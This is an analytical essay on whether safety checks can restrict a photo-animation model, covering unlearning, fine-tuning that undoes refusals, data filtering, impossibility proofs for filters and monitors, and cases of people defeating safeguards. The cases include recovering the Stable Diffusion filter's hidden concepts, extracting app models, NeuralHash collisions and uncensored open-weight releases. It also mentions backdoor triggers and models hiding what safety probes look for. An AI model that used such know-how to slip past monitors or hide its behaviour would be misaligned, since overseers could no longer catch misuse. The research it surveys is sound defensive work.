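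Training lowers the model's average error over the sampled pictures. The refused pictures include no profiles, so animating a photographed profile doesn't add to that error. The rule "return a blank video for a photograph of a real person" fits the training examples perfectly, but so might "return a blank video for a photographic face with two level eyes that point at the camera". A model that learned the second rule would animate the man at the bus stop and refuse a frontal picture of a waxwork. The model learns whichever rule is easier to learn, as the classifier that detected camera grain did.

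The permitted examples can make this worse. Customers want to animate painted profiles, so the developer includes plenty of them, each paired with a good video. The photograph from the bus stop resembles these paintings in pose and outline, perhaps more than it resembles any frontal portrait. If so, training on them teaches the model to animate the man. Finding a jaw and moving the corner of a mouth is much the same task in a painting as in a photograph, and the model probably uses the same weights for both. If the developer continues unlearning until the model fails to animate photographed profiles, it may fail on painted ones too.

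Protein models show some of this sharing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences with and without viral proteins, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much on viral proteins as those trained with them (95% interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, they improved 99% as much. The permitted examples therefore taught the models part of the excluded skill.

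A network that outputs a blank video may also still have the skill it appears to lack. It may find the face and work out its movement as before, and suppress the result only in the last few layers. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning typically leaves a model's capabilities almost unchanged and adds a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour, by which they meant a learned change in the weights, not a program around the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports the same account of safety fine-tuning.

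O'Brien and colleagues have good evidence that unlearning can leave a model with the knowledge it was meant to remove. They used circuit breaking to suppress a language model's knowledge of dangerous biology, which they measured with harmless questions on related topics. When they then fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge soon returned. Other models that had never learned the biology did not improve when trained on the same text, so the text was not the source of the knowledge.

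Wang and colleagues' source-only experiments are close to the unseen-profile case, because the models had no examples of the domains on which they were meant to fail. In 19 of 20 pairs of digit collections, accuracy outside the source domain fell to 21% or less. In the other, a model trained on synthetic digits still recognised 39.2% of handwritten ones, down from 60.4%. In a related test, the researchers authorised a model only for digits on coloured backgrounds that carried a special mark, but it still recognised 42.7% of plain handwritten digits with the same mark.

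Wang and colleagues think a score of "barely 42.7%" would discourage unauthorised users. That is reasonable for a classifier, since a machine that misreads most digits is of little use for sorting post. A low success rate is much less reassuring for the animation program, because a user who gets a smear from three photographs of a stranger and a convincing video from the fourth can delete the smears and keep the video.

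O'Brien and colleagues note that prompts designed to get round a language model's safety fine-tuning tend to succeed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempts to plant false beliefs about dangerous procedures in a model have a similar weakness, in that they do not yet generalise reliably.

A developer could probably train the model to refuse most profiles and reflections by adding thousands of them to the refused photographs. But someone has to think of each kind of image first, whether profiles or faces behind wet glass, and each addition brings the refused examples closer to paintings that the model still has to animate.

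### What happens when users train the model further

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning has consistently undone the best refusal training and unlearning within dozens of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. Inventors of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers have attacked these defences, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts examples and the second counts steps. In batches of 16, 10,000 examples make 625 steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

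Users can weaken a model's safeguards without intending any harm. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI warn in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can do this. The Wikipedia experiment is an example. A studio that fine-tunes the animation model on hand-drawn cartoons might cause it to animate photographs of real people again, perhaps without ever noticing.

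### Keeping the skill out from the start

If suppressed skills come back so easily, a developer might try to keep the model from ever learning them. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing text on dangerous biology from the training data. Their filter sent any document with two or more terms from a blocklist to a classifier, then dropped those the classifier flagged. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training set, much of it harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

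The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of biology text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with circuit breaking. This may be because fine-tuning only has to reverse a small change in a model whose skill was suppressed, but has to teach the subject to a model that never learned it.

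That is a lot of training steps, but they cost little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. In their own experiments, restoring the lost performance on viral proteins cost at most about $80 in computing time for the largest model and far less for the small ones. The cost rose with model size, so it may be higher for much larger models. The main obstacle may be finding the data, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

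Adding other training steps can also make filtering more effective, though it doesn't always. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also ran gradient ascent on medical text at intervals during pretraining. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to contain false facts and trained the filtered models on them, but this often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the biology-related text helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

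However, Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one implementation of filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The details of the filter may explain why this result differs from others, but developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it, so nobody can compare the cases precisely. The studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed suggest that filtering works for whole fields of science and engineering, but doesn't give durable protection when the target is a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency, such as toxic language or a failure to refuse.

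In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental challenge about what the *Deep Ignorance* experiments measured. Many different sets of weights can give the same output for every input, yet later training can change some of them faster than others. The researchers put the filtered and unfiltered models into such equivalent forms and retrained them. After 293 adjustments, the original filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model. In an equivalent form, the filtered model reached 69.3%, which closed the gap. The ranking can also reverse, since an equivalent form of the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered one.

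Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for the form of the weights. Their theoretical result supports the narrower claim that a lack of information about the refused task does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. They construct a simple model that has no such information and still recovers in one step. The experiments are small, with three runs of each kind, and 293 adjustments are far fewer than 10,000 steps. But the experiments do show that retraining speed is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten.

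However durable it is, filtering suits dangerous biology better than it suits the animation program. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered biology questions well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand text. A user of the animation program always supplies the missing facts, since the photograph contains everything the model needs to know about the face of the man at the bus stop. The developer would have to remove the general skill of animating faces. Most of the clips that teach this skill presumably show real people, so removing them would also leave the program unable to animate the painted minister.

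Researchers are also trying to confine the unwanted skill to a small, separate module that the developer can remove before release. During training, examples from the refused class change only the weights of that module, while the other examples train the rest of the model. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, this gives the developer two models, a full one for trusted users and a restricted one for everybody else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a version called GRAM, with several modules that a developer can include or leave out in any combination. A single training run then replaces many separate runs on filtered data, and the results stay close to those of filtering as the models grow.

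A user can disable a check that came with the program, but cannot switch on a withheld module whose weights never left the developer's servers. Someone could still train a replacement, and that might not cost much if these models resemble filtered ones in this respect too. The approach also works only if the skills can be separated. Withholding a module for photographed faces achieves little if the rest of the model learns to move faces from paintings and applies this to photographs.

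### The check is a learned classifier too

The acceptability check has the same problem with frontal portraits, because it learns from the same photographs. If they contain no profiles, it may give the photograph of the man at the bus stop a low score and let it through. Toxin families left out of training caused the same problem for the biological checks. Even the filter in *Deep Ignorance* used a classifier, trained on 198,184 documents. Wherever the developer puts the restriction, something has to sort examples into refused and permitted, and it can get unfamiliar ones wrong.

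The usual reply is that a developer can train, test, tune and replace a separate check without damaging the base model. If the developer discovers the problem with profiles and adds 5,000 photographs of them to the check's training set, the check may wrongly refuse more waxworks in profile, but the videos made from the painted profiles it accepts will be exactly as good as before. With unlearning, the same 5,000 photographs could make the painted heads turn less smoothly, and the developer would have to inspect many kinds of videos to find out. The loss of accuracy that Hong and colleagues saw in the source domain is this kind of damage.

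The check is also easier to test. It gives each picture a score, so the developer can run it on 10,000 new photographs and count the misses. To test a retrained animation model, the developer has to generate 10,000 videos and decide whether each one is bad enough to be harmless. If the check is too strict, the developer can raise the threshold in a minute, whereas a model that returns too many blank videos needs more training.

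Keeping the check separate from the model also protects it from accidental damage. The cartoon studio might unknowingly weaken a trained restriction, but it would leave the check and its threshold unchanged as long as it kept using the wrapper.

These advantages make the check easier to maintain, but they don't help it recognise kinds of photograph that nobody has thought of. The developer has to find a gap before fixing it, and the fix reaches only the copies that users update. Like any separated rejector, the check also can't use what the base model has learned about faces.

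The reply also doesn't address users who want to remove the restriction. To remove a trained restriction, they at least have to find data and do some training, even if that costs less than $100. Casper and colleagues call external filters on open-weight models "trivial" to disable, so they leave filters out of their list of safeguards made for such models.

A developer can use more than one method. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made up for some weaknesses of filtering by stopping models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, although no combination of methods withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied the information. The animation developer could train the model to return blank videos and also put a check in front of it. As with two checks, this adds little if both fail on the same pictures, and the picture of the man at the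 bus stop may well get past both if they were trained on the same frontal portraits.

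## Can a check smaller than the model recognise everything it should refuse?

Adding photographs of faces in profile to the training set would probably fix the check's mistake about the man at the bus stop. For some models, though, researchers have proved that every check of a certain kind must fail on some inputs, whatever its training set. These proofs concern checks that run as intended and that nobody has removed. They depend on assumptions about the model, the check and the user, and some real systems meet those assumptions much better than others.

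### Judging what a program will do

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider language models that can read and write computer programs. Suppose the developer wants to refuse any program that would cause harm when run. A list of forbidden words is little help, because two programs can do the same thing and share hardly any text.

The difficulty comes from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. If some programs have a property in what they do and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a check could always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. For any program Q that leaves files alone, we could write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files exactly when Q stops, so the check would reveal whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved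 in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such check can exist.

A larger check would not help, because the theorem covers all algorithms. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length, so Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, though they point out that detecting malicious software remains hard in practice. The theorem also allows a check that refuses every program it cannot verify. Such a check would miss no harmful programs but would refuse many harmless ones.

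None of this affects the animation program. There are 2^6,291,456 possible pictures of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits per pixel. That number is huge but finite, so in principle a table could list the right answer for every picture.

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, about output filters, that does work for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. Suppose the filter should block "attack at dawn" and allow "happy birthday". Some user might know a code in which "happy birthday" means "attack at dawn", so the filter has to block both. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must block either everything or nothing.

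This standard is very strict because the filter has to account for every code any user might know. In practice, the user usually has to tell the model which code to use, and an input check can examine those instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover a filter with access to both input and output. But they argue that instructions for a code are a kind of program, which leads back to the problem of predicting what programs do.

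### Harmless parts of a refused whole

A check can also judge every input correctly and still not prevent the harm. Glukhov and colleagues mention a loophole that Isaac Asimov described in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots from harming people. Several robots each carry out a step that seems innocent, and together the steps poison someone. Similarly, a user could ask a language model for ordinary pieces of software in separate conversations and combine them into a program that the model would have refused to write. The check has no information about the other pieces or the plan.

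Even a model that can answer only yes or no could reveal any text, one binary digit at a time, if it can follow the necessary instructions and the input check allows them. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight binary digits each, would take 24,000 questions.

However, the user has to know how to divide the task and combine the results. Glukhov and colleagues note that someone who could assemble a forbidden text from single letters would already know the text. Dividing a task is most worrying when the parts are hard to make but easy to combine, and the researchers think developers have to assess this case by case.

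They also describe how to avoid this problem by accepting only requests that fit a short list of approved templates. The developer can then examine every permitted request in advance. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same request, a table of answers could replace it, and such a table would be far less useful than a language model.

### Hiding a request behind a long computation

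*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a later result that depends on the check's size. It studies an input check that runs much faster than the model behind it. The check's developer can try inputs on the model during training, but the check has no access to the model's weights in use. There are many different innocent inputs, and the check must accept nearly all of them, since otherwise it could refuse everything.

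The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that takes little time to create but a long, predictable time to open. In the best-known design, proposed by Rivest and colleagues in 1996, opening the message requires squaring a number repeatedly. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed it up. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptographers have not found one in decades of work.

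Under these assumptions, the theorem is:

> For any source G of varied innocent inputs, there are a model M′ and a source G′ of disguised inputs such that M′ carries out the requests hidden in the inputs from G′, and no check that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell whether an input came from G or G′.

The proof starts from a program that imitates ordinary users and, like any text generator, makes random choices as it writes. The proof replaces those choices with a sealed message, which looks random to any program without enough time to open it. The resulting input might be an ordinary request for a poem, and a fast check would find nothing odd about it. The model M′ is specially built to work out which choices produced the text, open the sealed message and carry out the request inside. On innocent inputs, it almost always behaves like an ordinary model.

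The formal theorem states "significantly faster" more precisely. If opening the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers checks whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the proof doesn't specify. If t is a trillion, the limit, ignoring constant factors, is about 63 billion steps (one-sixteenth of t) when ε is 0.9, but only a million when ε is 0.5. A developer whose check needs a tenth of the model's computation therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the check is too small.

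The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), notes that real checks, such as Llama Guard 4, are usually much smaller than the models they protect. This makes the assumption of a gap realistic, though a model's number of weights only roughly indicates how many steps it can perform in sequence.

The larger doubt is about M′, because the theorem proves only that some models behave this way, not that every model does. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes the broader claim in its headline. In the original paper, Ball and colleagues concede that M′ may seem contrived, but reply that flaws that seemed contrived have later proved serious. In 2016, for instance, an attacker used one in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than $60 million.

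The revised version gives a better reply, which is that an outside party who can't inspect a model needs a check that works for every possible model. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on one standard filter for all companies. It has less force for the animation developer, who trained the model and needs a check only for that one. Its force is intermediate for a developer who builds on weights downloaded from a stranger, because the stranger could have added a hidden mode. The original paper has stronger theorems for models that share a secret key with an attacker or have a matching public key. Against those models, even a check with much more computing power than the model would fail, as long as it couldn't break the encryption.

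Ordinary language models partly resemble M′, because they can often decode a disguised request when asked. In small experiments, Ball and colleagues found that two open guard models missed many known harmful prompts, and usually missed more when the prompts were disguised. This supports the practical concern about weak checks, but the disguises were far simpler than time-lock puzzles, so a somewhat better check might recognise them.

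### Which assumptions hold for the animation program

M′ has to find a hidden request, decode it and act on it. The animation model can't do this. It takes a picture, performs roughly the same calculations whatever the picture shows, and produces a video. If someone scrambles a photograph until the check can't find a face, the animation model also receives the scrambled picture and presumably animates noise.

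The animation program does use much more computing power than its check, since the check might run in milliseconds while the video takes minutes. But most of that computing power goes into producing the frames. Recognising a photographed face takes much less, so the check may have all the computing power it needs.

A fixed type of input doesn't always make the problem easy. A model that designs proteins may accept only sequences of amino acids, but whether a sequence is dangerous depends on what the protein does in a living body, and finding that out could take a long simulation or an experiment. The animation program could also lose its advantage if the developer let users add written directions, such as "she turns and smiles". The better the program became at following complicated directions, the more it would resemble a general-purpose model.

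The theorems don't apply to the simple animation program, but that doesn't show that a perfect check is possible for it. The check and the animation model are separate networks that learned from different examples, so the check may misjudge some photographs that the model animates well. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) lists small, precise changes to an input among the known ways to make a model give a wrong output. Such changes can exploit the check's errors without hiding any message. The argument about harmless parts also partly applies, because users can combine permitted videos with other material afterwards.

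### Using a larger check or rewriting the input

The simplest reply to Ball and colleagues is to make the check as powerful as the model. They ask why anyone would then keep the original model, since the developer could use the check in its place. They also ask who would make sure the check behaves well.

That objection has some force for language models, where the same kind of network can judge a request and answer it, but not for the animation program, since even a very large face classifier can't make videos. And a developer who trusts a language model but not its users could run the model twice, once to judge the request and once to answer it. This would take more computation, but it wouldn't make the original model redundant.

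Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. Their theorem doesn't establish this for every system, because the computing power a check needs depends on how hard it is to recognise the inputs it should refuse. It also doesn't show that a check as large as the model would succeed.

A developer might also have the wrapper rewrite doubtful inputs into safe ones instead of refusing them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't always work if the rewriting is continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the input changes the rewritten version only slightly. For example, if inputs lie on a scale from 0 to 10 and everything below 5 is safe, a useful wrapper leaves 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged. Continuity then forces it to leave 5 unchanged too, so at least one input stays at the edge of the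 safe range. Under stronger assumptions, some inputs remain clearly unsafe after rewriting.

The acceptability check isn't continuous, because it passes one picture and refuses another that scores slightly higher. This version of the theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but Bhatt and colleagues also prove discrete versions that don't require continuity. Their results don't rule out training the model differently, or defences that sacrifice usefulness, such as a low threshold that also refuses many waxworks.

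### Reading the model's internal state

If M′ decodes a sealed message and carries out the request, the request must appear somewhere in its internal calculations. A check that reads those calculations could reuse the model's decoding, so it might need little computing power of its own. The theorems about external checks don't cover this design. Glukhov and colleagues also leave it out of their analysis, though they doubt that anyone could guarantee its reliability. Some developers now use such checks on hosted models.

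Theoretical obstacles remain even when a check has access to the model's internal state. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a result by Christiano and colleagues in which, under a strong cryptographic assumption, an attacker can build a hidden trigger into a model that makes defence impossible. The paper acknowledges the usual objection that ordinary training wouldn't produce such a trigger by accident, but proposes that safety training might still teach a model to hide what a probe looks for. This is a hypothesis about training, and a much weaker claim than the theorem about deliberate attackers.

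### Adding an output filter

Output filters can work very well when the developer knows exactly what to block. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched answers for a known set of secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. The filter only had to look for those secrets, however the attacker asked for them.

For less clearly defined harms, Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. They assume that the filter has no access to the true measure of harm, which may take far longer to compute than the time the filter has. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

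Villa and colleagues object to the way the theorem constructs its harmful answers. The theorem alters the model so that it hides a message in an answer that seems innocent, and alters the measure of harm so that it decodes the message and counts the answer as harmful. The filter fails because it can't decode the message. This kind of failure is possible, but we can infer little from it about a filter whose developer can define harm in advance.

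Villa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result about pairing a "creative" model that proposes answers with a "boring" one that accepts or rejects them. If each does its own job reliably, including under attack, the combination is reliable too. Separating intelligence from judgment can therefore work in principle, but the theorem assumes that the boring model is reliable. They acknowledge that this model may have to be about as complex as the one it oversees.

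Experiments haven't settled how much harm a good output filter must miss. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that as filters were given more computation, the rate of harmful answers fell but levelled off above zero. Dutt and colleagues argue that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible, and that a limited filter can't catch all the rest. But they used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, and most of their filters relied on keywords too. Some of the remaining answers they counted as harmful may have been harmless ones that contained a keyword.

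A lifelike human face is visible in the finished video, so an output filter for the animation program wouldn't have to predict distant consequences, as a filter for business plans would. It would still have to distinguish a real person from a very good waxwork.

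## What happens to the check when users hold the code?

The proofs about small checks apply only when the check runs on every input. Developers can ensure this on their own servers. But once the animation program is on a user's computer, the user decides which parts run, and the base model works just as well without the check.

A picture that passes the check reaches the base model unchanged, so a user who deletes the check gets the same videos as before, plus the ones the developer wanted to prevent. By contrast, deleting the component that turns the base model's output into pixels would leave the user with no video.

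### Removing, reading and testing

Reverse engineering lets users remove the check, find out what it looks for, and test it on as many inputs as they like without the developer noticing. How much work this takes depends on the form of the release.

| | Open code and open weights | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the check | A small programming job, because the source code shows where the wrapper calls the check | A job for somebody who can work with processor instructions or recover the base model from the program |
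| Reading the criteria | Thresholds and word lists are in plain view | Thresholds and word lists are on the machine, but encryption or an unfamiliar format may hide them |
| Testing offline | Unlimited, with exact scores | Unlimited, but often with only a pass or a refusal to go on |

Removing the check from a copy of the model raises that copy's miss rate to 100%. It also lowers the false-refusal rate to zero, which gives even people who don't want to fake videos of strangers a reason to remove it. The illustrator who has about one drawing a week wrongly refused would be better off without the check. Whoever removes it only needs to run the base model, not understand how it animates a face.

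The criteria are only partly readable in either form. A threshold or a list of forbidden words is easy to understand once somebody finds it, but a learned classifier has no written rule. If the animation check has learned to refuse only faces with two level eyes, that rule doesn't appear in the code. People have to feed the check pictures and look for a pattern, as Murdoch did with banknotes.

Offline testing makes that search easy. If the check takes 20 milliseconds per picture, one computer can try about 4.3 million pictures a day, and the developer has no record of them. On a hosted service, that many attempts would at least be easy to notice.

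Someone who can remove the check has little reason to study it. Reading and testing it matter more to people who have the compiled program but lack the skill to change it, and to people who want to get past the same check somewhere else. A study of phone apps found one model for "liveness detection", which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, in 81 different apps. Anyone who extracts it from one app can practise on it before trying the other 80. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious users may be able to find flaws in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones. If an animation developer put the same check in a download and on a website, visitors to the website could use the download to practise getting past it.

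### The Stable Diffusion safety filter

Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, with public code that included an undocumented filter for explicit images. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the filter operated and what it detected.

It was an output filter that relied on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. The filter computed the image's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and compared it with 17 stored embeddings, each of which stood for a sensitive concept. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Write e(x) for the embedding of image x, vᵢ for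 the embedding of concept i and tᵢ for that concept's threshold. The filter replaced the image with a black square if, for any of the 17 concepts,

> cos(e(x), vᵢ) > tᵢ − a

The thresholds ranged from 0.18 to 0.22. The adjustment a was normally 0, but it rose to 0.01 if the image was close to any of three other "special care" concepts, which turned out to stand for children. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.185 to a concept with a threshold of 0.19 would normally pass, but the filter would block it if the image also seemed to show a child.

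Anyone could read the code and the thresholds, but the developers had published the concepts only as embeddings, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues compare this to storing a password as a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hashing does little to protect a weak password, because an attacker can hash every likely password and look for a match. The hidden concepts were short English phrases, and the filter's purpose suggested which ones to try. Testing long lists of words took about a minute on one graphics processor. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, along with two of the three special-care concepts. After releasing the paper, they learned that the words had already been public in a little-known repository of LAION, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. That list confirmed their results and supplied the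 missing phrases.

All 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity. None covered violence or gore, and the researchers easily produced such images. The filter also missed some of the sexual images it was meant to catch. One cause is that a single embedding summarises the whole picture, and the explicit part may be small.

The filter also made some strange false refusals. When the researchers asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15, although none was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen pictures are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. Rando and colleagues found that CLIP places pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work). In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes getting a black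 square while trying to generate an image of dolphins. Users could see that the filter made mistakes, but they needed access to its workings to find out why.

Outsiders had little time to test the filter. Stability AI announced a controlled release of the model to researchers on 10 August 2022, but the developers added the filter only three days before the public release on 22 August.

When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect. The developers had hidden the filter's list of concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues considered this a valid reason but thought the secrecy did more harm than good. For example, a company building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion could not easily have known that the filter did not block violence, so it might not have added a filter of its own. A hidden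 list can also conceal censorship. Rando and colleagues wanted developers to document their safeguards, publish known failures and name a contact for reporting new ones. They also thought removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter.

Users could avoid the filter without recovering the hidden words. Boykis wrote later in 2022 that the model was available in two versions. The one in the Diffusers library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included the filter. People with a suitable graphics processor could instead download a version without the filter, which came with only a written list of what counted as misuse.

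Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Much of this involves altering the models as well as avoiding filters, so a better filter would not have prevented all of it. Improving the 17 concepts also could not have affected people who were not running the filter.

### How well phone apps protect their models

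Stable Diffusion's code was open, so phone apps are a better guide to compiled programs. Many include machine-learning models that their developers would rather keep private.

For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 602 of these (41%), the model files were unencrypted, so anyone who downloaded and unpacked the app could extract the model. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them.

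The other 866 apps used encryption, but an app has to decrypt its model on the user's own phone before running it. Sun and colleagues tested 82 apps with deliberately simple tools, allowing about two hours for each. They couldn't get the model running in 53, in some cases because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted the decrypted model from 18 of the remaining 29, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). Because developers often buy the same model from the same supplier, those 18 cases affected 347 apps, about 40% of the apps that used encryption.

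The 62% figure is only a rough guide. The researchers favoured apps whose models looked easy to extract, which probably made it too high. But a skilled person with a week would do better than a simple tool with a two-hour limit. Extra protection didn't always help. One loan app encrypted its models twice, and the researchers still recovered them.

The researchers then contacted 12 major companies whose apps had leaked models, and five replied. One had not known that its unencrypted models could leak, and another had not understood what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models. The fifth, which did encrypt its models, began discussing how to improve its security.

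The problem remained in 2024, when *DeMistify* described a tool that automatically extracts models from apps and runs them for other purposes. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. This shows that one program can do most of the work of extracting and reusing models from more than a thousand apps, without an expert studying each one. It doesn't show that encrypted models had become easier to extract, because the sample included apps without encryption.

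Both studies measured whether outsiders could extract a model from a compiled app, and the later study also measured whether they could use it elsewhere. Neither set out to remove an acceptability check, but someone could avoid the animation program's check without removing it, by extracting the base model and running it in another program.

### What outsiders learned from Apple's software

Two cases at Apple involve reading and testing code. In August 2021, the company announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse in its iCloud photo service. The system used NeuralHash, a program that turns a picture into a string of 96 binary digits. Unlike a password hash, this string should stay the same when the picture changes only slightly, so a resized copy still matches the original.

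About two weeks later, a GitHub user apparently using the pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash. OSNews reported that Ygvar had worked it out from earlier versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, noted in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that the code was already in iOS 14.3. Few people had a reason to look for it until Apple announced its purpose.

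The reconstruction let anyone test NeuralHash on their own computer, and people soon found out which ordinary edits changed a picture's code. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) reports that within hours somebody claimed to have produced a collision, a pair of different images with the same code. Finding one by blind search should take about 2⁴⁸ (roughly 280 trillion) attempts, so the speed of the discovery shows how much easier the search becomes when people can study the program itself.

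Apple replied that the reconstruction was of a generic version, not the one it would use for iCloud Photos, and that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. 9to5Mac pointed out that to trigger a false match in the real system, outsiders would still need the database of codes for illegal images, which they didn't have. Apple had in effect kept the list of codes separate from the program that computes them, and only the program had leaked. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the collision was unsurprising and didn't really change the situation, which is a reasonable view of a system whose designers expected outsiders to know the algorithm.

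*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 paper, reports another weakness in NeuralHash. When the inputs were all human faces, the tests found several collisions between visibly different images. Apple had by then withdrawn its proposal after criticism over privacy and security, but NeuralHash was still on all its devices. Outsiders could keep finding flaws in the program, but they couldn't learn from it what Apple was using it for, and the company had not disclosed this.

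In the second case, from 2024, a Reddit user found files of written instructions for one of Apple's language models among the system files of a software update. One file appeared to belong to a check on an image generator. It listed unsafe categories and contained instructions to label each request as safe or unsafe. A blog post about the discovery, *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions*, cautioned that the files might be left over from development and have no effect on what users see.

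By July 2025, somebody had decrypted and published safety files from Apple's on-device models, and readers of the discussion site Hacker News were going through their word lists. One of them, trebligdivad, noticed a file that combined many phrases about death with rules for capitalising Apple's brand names. Another pointed out that a common online euphemism for killing seemed to be missing. These were casual comments, and the readers had not tested how the files affect a working device. But they show that people can check a word list much faster than a classifier. Anyone who opens the file can see that a word is missing, but finding out that a face classifier fails on faces in profile takes many test pictures.

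### Why one removal can serve many users

Once somebody publishes a copy of the animation program without the check, other users no longer need the skill to remove it themselves. The best figures on such copying concern language models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 that somebody had deliberately altered to remove the trained tendency to refuse. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original, in formats that run on ordinary computers.

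The people who make the originals are mostly not the people who make the copies. Of the at least 1,055 accounts that had published originals, 61% had published only one, and 24% had also published copies. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. One of the three runs a public system where people can request a conversion. One producer made 192 originals, from which other accounts made about 1,800 copies. Most people who use an altered model therefore rely on one person to remove the refusals and another to make the result easy to run, and they need neither skill themselves.

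Producing the originals has also become easier. It required knowledge of how language models work internally until November 2025, when a new tool automated the process. Output then rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing a model's safeguards has recently become far more accessible and popular.

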